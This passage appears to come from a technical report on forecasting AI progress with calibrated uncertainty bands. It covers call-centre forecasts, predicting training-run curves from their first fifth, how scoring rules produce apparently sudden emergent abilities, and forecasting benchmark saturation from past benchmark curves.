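On Tuesday 2 September 2003, the day after Labor Day, far more people than usual called the bank. The forecast based on past Tuesdays was much too low. Updating it with the calls up to 10 AM moved it part of the way towards the true curve, and using the calls up to noon moved it much closer. The same thing happened to a lesser degree on Wednesday and Thursday, and by Friday the three forecasts nearly agreed.

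The forecast could be corrected because the extra calls came throughout the day. On past days, a busy morning had usually meant a busy afternoon, so the estimated covariance raised the afternoon forecast when the morning was busy. If the surge had begun at 3 PM, the noon forecast would not have reflected it.

On some days, data from the morning improved the forecast much less. The largest error on any weekday was 68.9 calls with past days alone, 52.1 at 10 AM and 51.0 at noon, though these may be from different days. The noon band extended about 37 calls either side of the forecast on average, so an error of 51 probably put much of that afternoon outside it. For workload, the largest error at noon was 71.2, more than five times the average.

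A day like that barely changes average coverage. If the band had missed one entire afternoon and contained 96.4% of the counts on the other 63, its coverage would still have been 94.9%. Someone deciding how many staff to send home at noon would care a great deal about which day that was. The calculation also leaves out the holidays that Goldberg and colleagues removed beforehand, when a band based on ordinary weekdays would probably have done worst.

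### Forecasting a training run from its first fifth

Training a language model produces a curve of its loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model learns. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, the curve shows the average reward and usually rises. People who try many training settings want to forecast these curves so they can stop poor runs early and save computing time.

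Swersky and colleagues used Gaussian processes to forecast learning curves in 2014, in a method called freeze-thaw Bayesian optimization. Domhan and colleagues fitted a range of parametric formulas to learning curves in 2015. In 2023 Adriaensen and colleagues trained a neural network, LC-PFN, on synthetic learning curves. It takes the beginning of a new curve and returns a forecast with quantiles, without fitting anything to that curve.

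*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared LC-PFN with newer methods on 682 real training runs. The runs were 150 each of pretraining (the long first stage of training on text), fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, plus 232 by members of the public. Each method received the first 20% of a run and gave a median prediction and an 80% interval for its value at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the planned length.

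In one pretraining run, for example, the loss had fallen from 11.21 to 6.79 over the observed part. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which also received the run's settings, a description and some code, predicted a final loss of 4.98, with an interval of 4.48 to 5.50. The actual final loss was 5.14, and the other seven outcomes were also inside their intervals.

Zhao and colleagues compared each method's error with the error from repeating the last observed value. On loss curves, LC-PFN's error averaged 38% of that baseline (geometric mean), and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 34%. On reward curves, which are much noisier, LC-PFN's error was 87% of the baseline, and Claude Opus 5 did best with 57%. Relative errors were also high on the public's runs, at 93% for LC-PFN and 69% for Claude Opus 5.

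Much of the difficulty with the public's runs came from sparse and noisy records. These runs typically had 7 readings in each fiftieth of the run, compared with 59 in the other sets. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the denser curves to match and added noise, even the best smooth curve chosen in hindsight missed by almost as much as it did on the public's runs. The ECI record is even sparser.

### How often the intervals held

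The intervals varied in quality more than the central forecasts did.

| Forecaster | Tested on | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| LC-PFN | 350 mixed runs | 53% |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned on past runs | the same 350 runs | 73% |
| Small language model trained on past runs | the same 350 runs | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | final values of 308 runs | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | reward curves | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | reward curves | 69% |

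LC-PFN's central forecasts were good, but its intervals missed nearly half the outcomes. On the pretraining runs in this set, its error was 26% of the error from simply repeating the last value, compared with 18% for the best method. The likely reason is that it learned from synthetic curves that level off over a limited number of passes through the data, whereas a large language model's loss keeps falling slowly. This mismatch hurt the intervals more than the central forecasts.

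Chronos-2 is a general model for time series, which Zhao and colleagues trained further on past runs. The small language model has two billion parameters and was trained on 8,691 runs. To set the target intervals for its training, Zhao and colleagues fitted a formula and used its errors on runs left out of the fit. Goldberg and colleagues set the width of their bands in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues compared several versions on these same 350 runs, so the best version may look better than it would on new runs, but every version had a coverage between 80% and 83%.

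An earlier version's 80% intervals were instead too wide, containing 89% to 93% of outcomes when it generated its quantiles as text. A separate output trained specifically on quantiles reduced this coverage to 79% but raised the error of the central forecast by 4% to 17%.

Knowing a run's settings, such as its learning rate and model size, improved the small model's intervals but not its median. The median's error stayed at 52% of the last-value forecast's error. The pinball loss, a standard penalty for badly placed quantiles, fell from 169% to 64% of the last-value forecast's loss. The settings probably help identify the kind of run, and therefore how much such runs vary, even when the start of the curve already determines the best single guess.

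Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had low coverage on reward curves because it forecast continued improvement. Its forecasts were only slightly too high at 30% of the run but far too high by the end. On 30 runs in which the reward did keep rising, it was the only language model whose forecasts were not significantly too low. Forecasting continued improvement was wrong for most of the other runs, and the first fifth of a curve did not reliably show whether the reward would keep rising.

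Correct coverage also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful for a decision. In 33 groups of comparable runs, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol's quantiles to pick the run most likely to finish best. They picked the winner in 15 groups, compared with 23 when they simply chose whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark. Coverage is measured on each run separately, but choosing the best run depends on small differences between runs.

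### Which past curves help

Past curves help if they come from the same process as the new one. One simple method in the comparison finds the five past runs whose beginnings look most like the new run's, and averages what happened next. With other runs from the same experiment available, its error on loss curves was 15% of the error from predicting that the last value would continue. Without them it was 43%, and without any runs from the same source it was 62%. LC-PFN, which used no real past runs, had 38%. The simple method's error rose partly because of a shortage of data, since one large group of test runs had only two past runs left once those from the same experiment were excluded.

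Related runs also helped language models. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the complete curves of three related runs from a database of 1,726, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. Three random runs made almost no difference. However, the related runs more than doubled the error on between 11% and 16% of the forecasts.

Training on past runs can make forecasts worse when the new runs come from a different population. Zhao and colleagues trained a regression model on past runs from their curated sources and tested it on 129 newer runs, most of them smooth pretraining curves. Its error was 24% of the error from repeating the last value, the best result of any method. On the public's runs, the same model did 24% worse than repeating the last value.

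Sometimes the experimenter can make the curves comparable. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) uses model families whose loss curves, once rescaled, nearly coincide across sizes. Its method lays the beginning of a large model's curve over a small model's complete one and reads off the final loss. In tests of one training setting, it chose a value with almost no loss in quality after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion. This depends on training the small model in the right way beforehand. (Scaling laws for task performance, which also extrapolate from small models to large ones, come up in the next section.)

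### Breaks after the cut point

Zhao and colleagues scored only the training runs that finished, so their coverage figures leave out failures, much as the call-centre figures leave out holidays. If one run in ten failed and the interval missed every failed run, an interval that covered 80% of finished runs would cover only 72% of all runs.

They tested separately whether failures could be predicted, using 100 runs that failed and 200 that didn't. In some of the failed runs the loss jumped and never recovered, and in others the reward collapsed. When the data ended 2% of the planned run length before the failure, the better language models ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four. At 10%, this fell to about two in three. Warnings based on LC-PFN's forecasts did no better than chance. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the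 only monitor that caught at least half the failures was a rule that used the same criterion as had been used to identify many of them.

Other breaks are planned. Many training runs follow a schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, and cutting that rate bends the loss curve. One common schedule cuts the rate to about a third of its value after 80% of the data and again after 90%. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives a formula for the loss that takes the schedule as an input. When fitted to a loss curve from this schedule, the formula accurately predicted the curves under two other schedules. A forecaster who knew only the loss so far would have had no reason to expect the bends.

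Zhao and colleagues tested the value of such knowledge by training 72 small models. They froze part of the network in half of them 30% of the way through training, and forecasters saw only the first 20% of each run. Freezing raised the final loss by 0.116 on average, whereas runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 0.006. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could not tell from the curves alone which of two runs would finish with the lower loss. When given a description of the change, both were right on all 36 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098.

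A forecaster might have passed that test by assuming that any change does harm, so the researchers trained another 72 models in which some changes helped. In 18 pairs, the run that was behind at the cut point finished ahead. Both language models picked the wrong run in every one of these pairs when they worked from the curves, but picked the right one every time with the descriptions. These were large effects of a single kind of change, so the result is weak evidence about small or unfamiliar ones.

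Background information can also make predictions worse. Fine-tuning loss often drops each time the model starts another pass through its data. On one set of runs, Claude Opus 5 predicted about two thirds of the real decline when it was given only the curve, and 2.7 times the real decline when it was also given the planned number of passes.

The curves most like AI's record of best scores come from research agents, AI systems that repeatedly revise a solution and keep the best one so far. These curves stay flat for long stretches and occasionally jump. On single runs, neither the language models nor LC-PFN did better overall than a forecast that repeats the last value. When the best score never rose again after the cut point, GPT-5.6 Sol still forecast a gain 81% of the time and Claude Opus 5 85%, compared with 25% for LC-PFN.

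Seeing the beginnings of many runs on the same task helped forecast the typical result. The two language models cut the error by about a third for the median final score, no better than a simple statistical baseline. For the highest final score among the runs, no method clearly beat the current best. The AI frontier is also the highest score among many attempts, so having more models per year may not make the next record much easier to predict.

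### From repeated curves to AI progress

A forecaster of AI progress can set the width of a band from past forecast errors, as the better bands here do, rather than from how closely a line fits the past. This means going back to earlier cut points, forecasting from each with only the data available then, and measuring the errors. Information from outside the curve, such as a planned increase in training compute, may also help, though the fine-tuning runs suggest caution about how much to move the forecast.

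The misses from one history are not independent repeats. Zhao and colleagues treat runs that branch off one another as a single unit when they calculate uncertainty, because they share part of their history. AI companies train successive models with overlapping data and methods and learn from one another's releases, so by a similar standard the whole frontier might count as one unit or a few. Older benchmarks are the closest substitute for past curves, and the section on single benchmarks uses them that way.

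No one knows, also, whether AI progress in the coming years will follow the same process as in past years. In the training-run tests, experimenters could check for this kind of change by holding out an entire source of runs, and the methods that relied most on closely related runs then lost much of their accuracy. AI forecasters can't run the same check because the future data don't exist yet.

A training run also has a planned end. Forecasters knew they had seen exactly a fifth of it, which helps a great deal in predicting a curve that will level off. Knowing the end may also have helped with the research agents. The models had some of their best results on a source whose time axis depended on when each run had finished, which a real forecaster could not have known. Without that source, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rose from 11% to 22% above that of the last-value forecast. AI progress has no agreed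 end point, so forecasters can't work out how much of the curve they have already seen.

These tests had enough curves to verify that coverage was good. With 350 independent runs, an estimated coverage of 80% has a standard error of about two percentage points. By contrast, only three non-overlapping one-year forecasts fit between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and late 2026. A 95% band that really covered only 74% of outcomes, like the calm band in the earlier jump example, would still contain all three outcomes 41% of the time.

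## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly with scale

A laboratory can train the same kind of model at ten sizes and plot the scores against model size, training compute or pretraining loss. Some of the best-known jumps come from plots like these. Part of their sharpness comes from how people score the answers, and a forecaster who knows the scoring rule can allow for that part in advance.

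### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They gathered published results for five families of language models and drew eight plots, with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and one point per model. On each plot, the scores stayed near chance up to some amount of compute and then rose well above chance.

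On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and LaMDA models until it reached about $10^{23}$. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with $3 \times 10^{23}$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$ did much better. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause, but the largest PaLM model later scored above chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times as much compute.

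The plots had few points. PaLM's score on Word in Context rose between one model and the next, which used ten times as much compute, so the rise would have looked just as sudden on the plot if the score had climbed steadily between them.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where answers cannot earn partial credit.

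### How a scoring rule makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains many of the jumps. Suppose the loss per token (a word or piece of a word) falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, and a task requires $L$ correct tokens in a row. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{task success} = p(N)^L$$

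Here $p(N)$ is the chance of getting one token right, $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one. With 20 tokens, the arithmetic is:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The first two rows show steady progress when measured by the number of wrong tokens. There are almost no perfect answers at a per-token accuracy of 0.80, but their share rises rapidly after that. Small tests sharpen the contrast. On 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has a 31% chance of scoring exactly zero, and one with 0.70 has a 92% chance.

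The same thing can happen with a single pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the share of passes at scale $s$ as $P(Z_s > \tau)$, where $Z_s$ is a continuous score and $\tau$ is the pass mark. If $Z_s$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, its mean starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute, and the pass mark is 3, the share of passes goes from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%.

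Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more test questions, every model scored above chance.

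BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, had supplied many of the claimed jumps. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In a list that one of the original researchers had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, since it also depends on how many tasks use those metrics. In a more direct test, LaMDA's jumps on tasks scored with the multiple-choice grade disappeared when those tasks were rescored with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

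Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. As small image networks grew, their accuracy at recognising handwritten digits rose steadily, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the score counted only sets in which the network recognised every digit correctly. These results do not rule out real jumps, and the researchers explicitly limit their conclusion to some of the abilities previously claimed to be emergent.

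### Thresholds that remain under continuous measures

In reply, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one fixed mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' scores on 12 datasets against pretraining loss. For each dataset, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight datasets the scores improved from the start. On the other four they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

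For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score. The threshold remained with both measures. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that is confidently wrong scores worse than that, so it can improve just by becoming less confident. Smooth improvement in the Brier scores of small models is therefore not always evidence of growing ability, which may weaken the LaMDA result a little.

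Du and colleagues found that scores rise gradually once the loss is below the threshold, so the curve has a bend rather than a jump. In the terms used for curves over time, this is a slope change. It is still a serious problem for forecasters, because a flat series of scores at chance level contains no information about where the bend will come.

The value of 2.2 is also specific to one corpus and one tokenization. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as the composition of the pretraining data stays fixed, though the curve differs greatly between tasks and does not always rise. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier research in which models with almost identical losses performed quite differently. Du and colleagues describe that research as a study of how model size and training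 algorithm affect performance after fine-tuning.

Even if the arithmetic of scoring is right, the measure people care about may itself be all-or-nothing, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For a user, the rise from 1% to 82% in the table is real, whatever happened to accuracy on individual tokens. The smooth measure helps predict that rise, but it can't replace the all-or-nothing score.

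### Identical recipes with different outcomes

Most scaling plots show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that could do the longer sums and models that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from low to high, while the average and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. A plot with one run per size can therefore show a jump or a steady climb, depending on which seeds the experimenter used.

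The clusters remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. They also found two clusters in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its last layer in 80 different ways and training it further on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. These clusters differed largely because models in the lower one had failed to learn how to give a valid multiple-choice answer. A model with three times as many parameters consistently scored around or above chance.

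Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied individual training runs of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very small for much of a run, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions of the model, at a time that varied from seed to seed. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

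The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the rise, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of a sudden internal change, although the models were small and the tasks simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, also concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps.

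### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to find the bend using only models that had not reached it. They describe a task score by

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - \ell,\,0) + B$$

where $\ell$ is the pretraining loss and $B$ is the chance score. The score is flat until the loss falls to $E$, and then rises in a straight line. Fine-tuning a model on examples of the task moves the bend to a higher loss, so weaker models start to succeed. More examples move it further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples $D$, fitted $E(D) = k(\log D)^a + C$, and extrapolated back to the handful of examples that a prompt contains.

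They fitted this law to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats (the usual unit of loss) of the true one. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models that had about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear, but on the other two tasks it needed models with about half.

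An error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a two- to threefold change in model size, based on a conversion from a further test by Snell and colleagues. They predicted that the LLaMA 2 family would start to succeed on a hard programming benchmark about 0.15 nats beyond its 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

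Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18, or 39%, closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. Results also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean scaling law in one laboratory's experiments but went up and down in another's, which used a different number of answer choices and a different model design. Some of this irregularity may be avoidable. The sudden rises fitted an S-shaped curve, and one task seemed to have no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

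Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on 144 past training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. The network takes the first 20% of a new run, including the losses on individual tokens, and predicts later scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-shaped curve to the average loss, had an error of 3.56 points even though they had the true future loss. The logistic laws' error was about four times as large on model families that differed from the training data as on runs that differed only in their seed.

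These errors look small partly because many scores hardly moved. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from past runs gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic law and 2.0 for the network. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of outcomes, so training on past runs gave nearly correct coverage, as it did for loss curves in the previous section.

The strongest results for abilities that small models lack come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a benchmark easier by degrees, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. Small models that score near zero on the original questions then get some of them right, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints increase. A single formula describes the effect of scale and hints together:

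$$\text{score} = \max\{F,\; B + (A - B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\}$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of compute or model size, $H$ is the amount of hint, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $F$ is the floor, and $B$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. On the rising part of the curve, increasing $H$ by one unit has the same effect as increasing $C$ by $\beta_2/\beta_1$ units. The forecaster fits the formula to small models at all hint levels, then sets $H$ to zero to forecast a larger model.

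Across five combinations of model family and benchmark, this cut the median error from 21 percentage points with a standard scaling law to 4.3. Given only the two smallest models of one family, the standard law predicted close to 100% for a model that scored 12%, whereas the hinted forecast was 3 points off. A variant in which a stronger model influences each choice of token extrapolated further. Using models with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, it predicted the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, while the standard law was 13 points too low.

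That accuracy depended on repeated runs. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one seed at each compute level, this variant's average error was 10.2 points, compared with 3.3 when they averaged over the available seeds. This fits the finding that single runs can succeed or fail by chance.

Van Adrichem and colleagues made the tests easier than a real forecast by leaving out combinations in which every model scored zero, which they considered trivial to predict. A forecaster doesn't know in advance that the next model will also score zero, and could wrongly predict a rise. The method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem, which will be harder to supply for tasks at the limit of human ability.

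### Carrying a band through the scoring rule

A forecaster who knows how a smooth quantity determines the score can predict that quantity, put a band around the prediction, and convert the prediction and both edges of the band into scores. If the score always rises with the smooth quantity, the conversion preserves the order of the curves, so a curve inside the original band is also inside the converted one. The coverage therefore stays the same, whether pointwise or simultaneous.

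Suppose five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have per-token error rates of 80%, 57%, 40%, 28% and 20%. Their success rates on the 20-token task are 0%, 0%, 0.004%, 0.13% and 1.2%. An ordinary straight-line fit to these success rates predicts 1.2% for a model with 100 times the compute of the largest, and the top of its 95% band is only 3.2%.

The error rates give a very different forecast. They halve every two steps, so the central forecast is an error rate of 10%. If the 95% band runs from half to twice that value, it covers 5% to 20%. In terms of task success, the forecast is 12% with a band from 1% to 36%, which includes both almost no progress and a steep rise. This band extends 11 points down and 24 points up. For a model with a central error rate of 1%, the same relative uncertainty gives a task success of 82% with a band from 67% to 90%, which extends further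 down than up.

After conversion, the central line is a median, not a mean. If the logarithm of the error rate is normally distributed, the mean success rate in the first case is about 14%, so a forecast of 14% instead of 12% minimizes the mean squared error in the success rate. A score on a 100-question test would scatter around the model's underlying success rate by about another 3 points.

The first band must be wide enough. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows with simulated runs that the uncertainty of an extrapolated power law for loss grows with the logarithmic distance from the largest small model. Its band assumes that the power law and its floor are correct. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against refitting the law to resampled data and reporting the spread of the predictions, because that spread leaves out the scatter of new runs. It instead proposes a conformal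 band based on errors in predicting runs further along the same axis.

Intervals built on underlying abilities can work well. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models by four hidden abilities and derives 95% intervals for their benchmark scores. Nearly all the intervals contained the observed score, and most were narrow. Their width came mainly from variation between models rather than from errors in the estimates.

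All of this depends on knowing the conversion beforehand. With a per-token accuracy of 0.90, success is 35% if the task needs 10 correct tokens and 1.5% if it needs 40. Whether errors are independent matters even more. If all the errors on a 20-token task fell in the same tenth of the answers, success would be 90% instead of the 12% expected if errors were independent. A forecaster can estimate the conversion from models that already score between the floor and the ceiling, but scores near zero leave it almost undetermined, as shown by the forecast of nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. Hints and fine-tuning help because they make it possible to estimate the conversion from weaker models. Even then, forecasts based on the two simpler kinds of hint erred in opposite directions on the longest extrapolations, so a band should allow for error in the conversion too.

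### Jumps that the conversion does not remove

The thresholds that Du and colleagues found remain a problem because the underlying measure is itself flat before the bend, so a forecaster who sees only chance-level probabilities has no trend to extrapolate. In that case, fine-tuning experiments can give a distribution for the bend's location, and the band for the score should combine the paths that follow from each possible location.

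When chance determines whether a run learns a skill, the prediction band needs two parts, one around the scores of runs that learn it and one around the scores of those that don't. Suppose 30% of runs at some size learn the skill and score about 90%, while the rest score about 5%. The average is 30.5%, but hardly any run scores close to that, as with the central forecast in the earlier jump model. Averaging over seeds makes the expected score easier to predict but doesn't make any single run more predictable, and a company that trains a very large model usually gets one run. The chance that at least one of several companies succeeds is higher. With five independent runs that each have a 30% chance, it is 83%.

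A change in the training recipe can alter how pretraining loss converts to scores. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), recent studies find that post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, often brings out latent abilities and causes models with similar pretraining compute to perform very differently. Reasoning models presumably brought a change of this kind. A forecaster who had predicted pretraining loss perfectly would still have converted it to scores with the old curve, and no experiment with the old recipe would have shown the error.

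## The record of single benchmarks

Older benchmarks are the closest AI equivalent of a call centre's past days, and the first months of a new benchmark are like the morning of the current day. After a benchmark is launched, scores climb and usually level off near the maximum. With enough old benchmarks, a forecaster could estimate the mean and covariance of such curves instead of assuming them.

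### From a library of old benchmarks to a forecast

The forecaster first lines the curves up by age, so that month 0 is each benchmark's launch, and takes the best score to date at each age. The forecaster then converts the scores to log-odds, which prevents impossible forecasts like the 125% in the earlier saturation example:

$$y = \ln\frac{s - F}{U - s}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $F$ is the score from guessing, and $U$ is the highest score anyone can reach. With $F = 0$ and $U = 1$, a score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes about 3. The forecaster estimates the mean and covariance of $y$ from the past curves, applies the BLUP to the new benchmark's first months, and converts the prediction and both edges of the band back to percentages.

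Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best scores on past benchmarks averaged −1 in log-odds (27%) six months after launch, with a standard deviation of 1. After eighteen months they averaged 1.5 (82%), with a standard deviation of 1.6. The correlation between the two ages is 0.7. A new benchmark has a best score of 12% after six months, or −2, which is one unit below average. The weight is $0.7 \times 1.6 / 1 = 1.12$, so the prediction for eighteen months is $1.5 - 1.12 = 0.38$, or 59%. The error has a standard deviation of 1.14, and the 95% band runs from 13% to 93%. If the best score after six months were 50%, the prediction would be 93% and the band would run from 59% to 99%.

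These bands treat the means and covariances as known. If the forecaster had to estimate them from 20 independent past curves, the first band would widen slightly, to between 11% and 95%.

The ceiling $U$ must be chosen carefully, because most benchmarks contain some faulty questions. At a score of 96%, lowering $U$ from 100% to 97% adds 1.4 units to $y$. Noise also grows towards both ends of the scale. On a test with $n$ questions and $F=0$, $U=1$, the standard error of $y$ is about $1/\sqrt{n\,s(1-s)}$. For 41 questions, that is 0.3 units at a score of 50% and 1 unit when the model gets 40 right. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, and a common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both right and wrong answers. The forecaster should also give each score its own noise variance, so that scores near 0% or 100% get little weight.

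### The nearest published forecasts

No published work appears to have forecast new benchmarks from a library of past benchmark curves and reported how often the actual results fell within its bands. Several studies come close in some respects.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a growth curve to the record scores on each benchmark separately and estimates the ceiling as part of the fit. The fitted ceiling was 94% for MMLU, an impossible 104% for the programming test HumanEval, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A benchmark's ceiling is hard to estimate from its own curve until the curve has flattened, which is a good reason to use information from other benchmarks.

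Ho and colleagues connect the benchmarks through a single shared ability, as in the ECI formula, though they accept that one number can't really capture what models can do. Forecasting with their model requires forecasting the shared ability, which the next section covers.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts models' scores on benchmarks they haven't been run on, and measures the coverage of its prediction intervals. In one test on 23 benchmarks, it hid ten scores on each and revealed 5 to 20 of the others. The 80% intervals contained close to 80% of the hidden scores, and their median width fell from 32.3 points with 5 revealed scores to 23.0 with 20. However, the method also used the same models' results on other benchmarks. If a new training method had raised every model's scores, those results would already have reflected it. Next year's models have no results yet, so this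 coverage doesn't carry over to forecasts of their scores.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) contains the test closest in form. It predicts an AI agent's score on a task after twelve hours of work, using the agent's scores after two and four hours and the curve shape suggested by other tasks in the same category. Over 248 combinations of task and model with positive scores, the median relative error was 10.7% with one type of curve and 10.9% with another. The horizontal axis is the running time of one agent, so the model stays the same along the curve. The test gives only central forecasts.

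People also reason informally from past benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, made when the best score was 72%. Some forecasters argued that benchmarks usually saturate soon after scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. The median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 81%, so forecasters expected about twice the gain that occurred, measured in log-odds. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected too little progress.

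### Why benchmarks are worse than call-centre days

The library of benchmark curves is small. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in the current fit of its index, all with scores from 2023 or later, and many are far from saturated. Using only the saturated ones would bias the forecast, because benchmarks that saturated by 2026 are more likely to have risen quickly. The forecaster should also include the observed part of each unsaturated curve, much as Kneip and Liebl did with fragments of electricity-price curves.

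Lining the curves up by age is at least sensible. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set are the factors most consistently linked to whether it has saturated. Its statistical model separates saturated from unsaturated benchmarks very well, but predicting when a new benchmark will saturate is harder.

Benchmark makers also choose tasks that current models fail, so most curves start near 0%, where log-odds are least informative. No frontier system reached 1% in the first tests of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would be 1.6 log-odds units, as much as a rise from 50% to 83%, even though a model at 0.5% can barely play the games.

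AI developers try to raise benchmark scores, whereas callers to a bank don't try to raise the day's call count. Some forecasters expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified partly because many laboratories optimise for it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts this benchmark first in its announcements. Developers' effort to raise scores varies between benchmarks and over time, and a past curve doesn't show how much of its rise came from that effort.

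The most damaging difference is that all the curves depend on the same few frontier models, whereas two days at a call centre have different callers even if they share a season. Reasoning models arrived on every benchmark at once and probably caused the broad rise that Epoch AI found. Lining the curves up by age hides this, because the same event can fall in month 6 of one curve and month 40 of another. The forecaster may then mistake one shared shock for many separate ones.

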